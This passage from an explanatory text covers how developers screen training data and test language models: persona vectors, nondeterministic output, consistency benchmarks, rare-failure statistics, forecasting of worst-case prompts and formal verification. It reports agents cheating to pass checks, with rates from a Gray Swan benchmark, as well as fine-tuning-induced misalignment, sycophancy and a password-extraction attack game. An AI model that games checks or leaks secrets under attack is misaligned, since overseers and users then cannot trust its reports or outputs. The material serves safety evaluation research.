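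The pattern of similarities was much the same in different models, with an average correlation of 0.84. The random rotations that make it hard to compare features between training runs don't affect this comparison, because rotating every vector together leaves the angles between them unchanged. Persona vectors also form early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from early checkpoints of Olmo 3 could still change the behaviour of the finished assistant.

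### Screening data before training

Developers can use persona vectors to screen a dataset before training a model on it. They run the dataset's answers through the model, measure how far the average activity lies along the vector for a trait, and compare this with the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same questions. Suppose the vector for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8). If the activity for the model's own answers averages (1, 1), they score 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. If the activity for the dataset's answers averages (2, 2), they score 2.8, and training on them would probably make the model more sycophantic.

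*From Data to Behavior* describes a related method. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the method averages the internal activity that the candidate data produces and adds this average to the model's calculations. Researchers can then see how the model's behaviour changes without having to train it on the data. Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers, so customers who fine-tune a commercial model through its developer's service can't use them.

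A short trial run can also give warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misalignment appeared in their tests only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the feature linked to morally questionable characters was already clearly more active when 5% of the answers were bad. They knew which feature to watch because they had already studied misaligned models, and nobody has shown that the method would reveal an unfamiliar problem.

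Subliminal data is the hardest case for screening, since nothing in the text expresses the trait. Hadley and Gultepe found a possible way to detect it. They gave a teacher model a trait by adding a vector to its internal numbers, then calculated the gradients that training another model on the teacher's output would produce. These gradients correlated with the added vector. An auditor would still need to know which vector to look for and which model the data will train, because the same data can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

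## Testing the finished model and proving things about it

Once a model is trained, developers can run it instead of forecasting its behaviour from the training data. But a test shows only how the model behaved in that test. The model might answer differently if given the same prompt again or the same question in other words, and it might fail on a kind of input that nobody tried. Developers can measure how much the answers vary by repeating and rewording prompts. For untried inputs, they have to extrapolate from their tests or prove something about a whole set of inputs at once.

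### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Most of the variation comes from sampling. If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "chair" 0.1, two runs choose the same token 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Testers therefore measure how often an answer occurs over many runs. If the true rate is 60%, a measurement from 100 runs will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and one from 10,000 runs by about half a point.

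The same prompt often produces different text even at a temperature of zero, where the program always outputs the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

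As in training, rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab found that when a finished model answers prompts, this order depends on the batch size, the number of requests the machine is serving together. The varying answers are often blamed instead on parts of the graphics processor finishing at unpredictable times and so adding their results in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same calculation on the same machine gave exactly the same result.

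In the earlier three-digit example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 came to 100 or 101 depending on the order of addition. When a machine is busy, each of its cores handles a different request and adds the numbers from left to right, which gives 100. When there are few requests, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits the sum between two of them. If one core takes the 100 and the other adds the two small numbers, the combined total is 101.

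Such a difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied, as "Queens" and "New York City" presumably were, but a long answer has many near-ties. Users can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

The remedy is to make every operation add its numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest case is attention, which may have to combine numbers from thousands of earlier tokens. Software usually divides these into enough equal pieces to keep the cores busy, such as four pieces of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The researchers instead fixed the size at 256, which gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232 however busy the machine is. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

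Fixing the order makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, neither of which the researchers had tuned much. The guarantee also holds only for one combination of hardware and software, because another processor may round differently.

Rounding differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning. Developers usually generate the model's answers with one program and update its parameters with another. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities, so the update is calculated as if a slightly different model had written the answers. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's runs, the reward collapsed partway through training. It did not collapse when both programs computed identical numbers, or when the researchers used a standard correction for the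 mismatch.

A repeatable answer helps a developer reproduce a fault, but it isn't more likely to be right, and a trivial change to the prompt can still alter it.

### Small changes to the question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading models keep answering correctly when a simple question is repeated or varied slightly. Google's benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, in groups of four, each built from one original question. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

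The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and each solved every group at least once. But they were consistently right, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, on an average of only 85.8% of groups (80.5% to 92.4%). Weaker models did far worse, and the least consistent one solved almost every group at least once but fewer than a fifth of them reliably.

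Some drop is inevitable if a model's errors are independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time. If its errors all fell on the same 3% of questions, it would still get four in a row right on the other 97%. The scores therefore show that the errors of the best models are scattered over questions they can answer, so a correct answer today gives a user only weak evidence about a similar question tomorrow.

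These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, in May or June 2026. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models improved significantly on the benchmark over the following months. Of the remaining errors, 73% were in visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than it did on text.

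### Predicting consistency from a single run

Asking every question and each of its variants ten times takes too much computation for a service in daily use. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained models to predict the results of such tests from one run. They studied two small reasoning models, Olmo 3 7B Think and Qwen3.5-2B, on questions about logic, mathematics and facts from Wikipedia.

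To get training data, the researchers ran the model under study ten times on each question. If seven runs gave the same answer, each of those seven got a consistency score of 6/9, the share of the other runs that agreed with it. The researchers also removed one part of the question at a time, ran the model ten times on each shortened version, and scored the question's sensitivity to that part by how much less often the original answer appeared. The forecaster was a copy of the same model, trained further to predict these scores from the question, the working notes and the answer.

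For Qwen3.5-2B, the table gives the correlation between predicted and actual rankings. The two commercial models were given the same run but were not trained on the task.

| Forecaster | Consistency | Sensitivity to removed parts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The trained forecaster also used less than a ten-thousandth as much computation as the commercial models. In the experiments with Olmo 3, hiding the working notes from the forecaster lowered its correlation for consistency from 0.57 to 0.32. The notes must therefore contain signs of uncertainty that a capable reader misses. Hiding them barely changed the correlation for sensitivity, which fell from 0.72 to 0.71.

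The consistency forecasts transferred poorly. When Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster on two of the three question sets and tested it on the third, the correlations for consistency were 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12. Further training on the new questions, for up to 600 updates, raised them to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19. The sensitivity forecasts transferred better, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.65 before any further training. A developer could use such a forecaster to flag doubtful answers to familiar kinds of question, but would need new training data for each new kind.

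### The arithmetic of rare failures

Tests on a sample of inputs are likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails on average once in 100,000 uses. The chance that it passes all of 10,000 tests is 0.99999 raised to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. At a million uses a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

A run of tests with no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so statisticians take 3/n as a 95% upper limit. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

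| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how common a behaviour is by running a model on prompts like those in real use. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), it has the same problem, losing precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

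Small rates of misbehaviour also add up when an agent works for hours. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a benchmark from the startup Gray Swan that measures how often agents cheat to pass a check instead of doing the task. Over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. If these rates held in daily work and each chance to cheat were independent, the probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances would be 55% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 98% for Claude Fable 5.2.

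### Estimating failures too rare to see

Importance sampling measures how often a rare failure happens by making it more common and then correcting for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to harmful answers. The researchers alter a model's internal numbers so that it gives such answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

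Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives it once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered version then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered version will be harmful, and 50 × 0.001/500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be no harmful answers among them 95% of the time. The method will miss any kind of harmful answer that the altered version doesn't produce.

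That approach estimates the risk of one prompt, but developers also need to know how likely the riskiest prompt among millions is to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test. The method relies on the fact that even a prompt that has never caused a failure has some probability p of causing one. Researchers can measure p by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular answer.

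The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. The riskiest of 1,000 prompts counts as about one in 1,000, the next as two in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

A straight line on this plot means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. In this made-up example the factor is two, and a test with 1,000 prompts supplies the first two rows:

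| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.14 |

The worst prompt in the test would almost never cause a failure, but a set of 100,000 prompts should include one that causes one about once in seven tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake, 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores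 gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 86%.

These experiments covered increases of at most a thousandfold, because checking a forecast requires measuring the larger set too. A developer who tests 10,000 prompts and expects ten billion uses would have to extrapolate a millionfold.

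### When real inputs differ from the tests

The forecast and the 3/n rule both assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that people will use. Suppose that ordinary prompts cause a failure once in ten million uses, but one prompt in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that causes a failure 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then about 11 in ten million. A random test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the unusual kind, and testers can't learn about that kind from the scores of the ordinary prompts.

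Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast does err in this direction on real prompts. They took user messages that a filter had marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the risk of the worst prompt for all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

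To study the cause, Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model has a secret password and users try to extract it. Only 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts contained no such attack 87% of the time, while a set of 891, representing real use, usually contained at least one. When the test set also came only from the mildest family of ordinary attempts, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled. They also proved that a forecast can be inaccurate even when the tests closely match real use on two common statistical measures, KL divergence and 1-Wasserstein distance. Two collections of prompts can be almost identical by both measures and still have very different worst cases if enough people use the model.

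They solve this by changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large one that represents real use, forecast the worst case in the large set from the small one, and train the model to reduce the error. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A version for developers who want to change the model as little as possible cut the error on the toxic messages by a factor of about 3. The training needs samples of the unusual prompts, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

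Training against a risk score can also lower the score without making the model safer. The score in the password game measured only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 full replies from each of their trained 4-billion-parameter models and found no leaks, compared with 388 before training. By the 3/n rule, this result rules out only leak rates above about 1 in 2,700 on prompts like these.

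### What a proof would add

A proof covers every input in a set, including those nobody has tried. The simplest kind of proof works out the range of values each unit can take for those inputs.

Someone might want to prove that the tent network from earlier, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), outputs less than 1.1 for every input from 0.4 to 0.6. The first unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so it contributes 0.8 to 1.2. The second lies between 0 and 0.1, so it subtracts 0 to 0.4. The output must therefore lie between 0.4 and 1.2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the upper bound combines the first unit's highest value with the second's lowest, and no single input produces both.

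The verifier can then split the problem according to whether the second unit is off or on. When it is off, the input x is at most 0.5 and the output is 2x, which lies between 0.8 and 1. When it is on, the output is 2 − 2x, which also lies between 0.8 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so two short calculations prove the claim for infinitely many inputs.

Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 30 of them can give about a billion. Good verifiers avoid most of these cases by tightening the ranges first and splitting only where they have to, but no known method always avoids the growth. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A single input is enough to show that a property fails, but if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, finding that input or ruling it out can take time that grows faster than any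 polynomial in the size of the network.

This describes the worst case, and many practical networks are easier. Even so, adding a layer can make a simple question hard. Stargalla and colleagues show that a computer can quickly tell whether a one-layer network has more than one region, but that doing so is hard for a two-layer network.

Katz and colleagues tried their verifier on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 units each. By the mid-2020s, verifiers could settle some questions about image networks with millions of parameters. They typically prove that no slight change to one picture's pixels will alter its label, so each new picture needs a new proof. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and their attention and smooth gates don't split neatly into an on case and an off case. An attribution graph describes the computation for only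 one prompt, so it can't substitute for a proof that covers many inputs.

### Estimates from the model's internal numbers

A weaker goal than proof is to use the model's internal calculations to estimate how often a failure will occur. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes such work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to use it against the worst behaviour of AI systems, including deliberate deception. In the deliberately simple test case, a small language model receives prompts drawn from a precisely defined distribution and always outputs its most likely next token. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular rare token.

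*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares two ways to estimate how often a model will produce a rare token. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such a prompt. It runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives to tokens, and calculates how often the rare token would score highest.

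Suppose the rare token's score is on average 10 below the highest score, with a standard deviation of 2. The token ranks first only when the gap is five standard deviations smaller than average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, that happens about once in 3.5 million prompts. A few thousand prompts are enough to calculate this rate, but if the standard deviation is really 2.5, the true rate is about once in 32,000, roughly a hundred times as often. A small error in describing the model's ordinary behaviour can therefore make the estimate for rare behaviour badly wrong. In the experiments, both methods beat simple random testing, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation.

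### Saying exactly what to prove

Both proofs and estimates of this kind require the property and the inputs to be stated precisely. For the tent network, the property was "below 1.1" and the inputs were "from 0.4 to 0.6". People usually want to know something like whether a chatbot will ever help a criminal, but there is no formula for deciding which texts count as help.

A developer has to replace such a property with one that a computer can check, and the replacement may leave out part of what matters. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which leaves out the same instructions in a different word order. In the password game, 170 of the 388 leaks before training contained the password only after the first token. A proof that the first token was never the password would not have ruled out those leaks, which were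 44% of the total.

If a model samples its output, the developer also has to prove that the probability of a given text is below some limit, such as one in a billion, rather than that the model never produces it. Before rounding, the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every text is possible. The proof must allow for rounding too, because a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the machine that runs the model, especially if the machine's results depend on how many other requests it is serving.

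The inputs are at least as hard to specify. A claim about all possible prompts will often be false, since a user can ask the model to repeat a forbidden sentence, and "ordinary prompts" has no exact meaning. One can define a set of prompts precisely, for instance by taking one 20-word question and allowing five listed options for each word. That gives about 95 trillion versions, far too many to test one by one, though a verifier might be able to cover them all together. But the proof wouldn't apply to a version in French, or to the same question at the end of a long conversation.

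Developers can prove more about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. A short program that blocks every reply containing the password guarantees that the exact password never reaches the user, whatever the model computes. A reply with the password spelled backwards would still get through, because the program blocks only the exact password.
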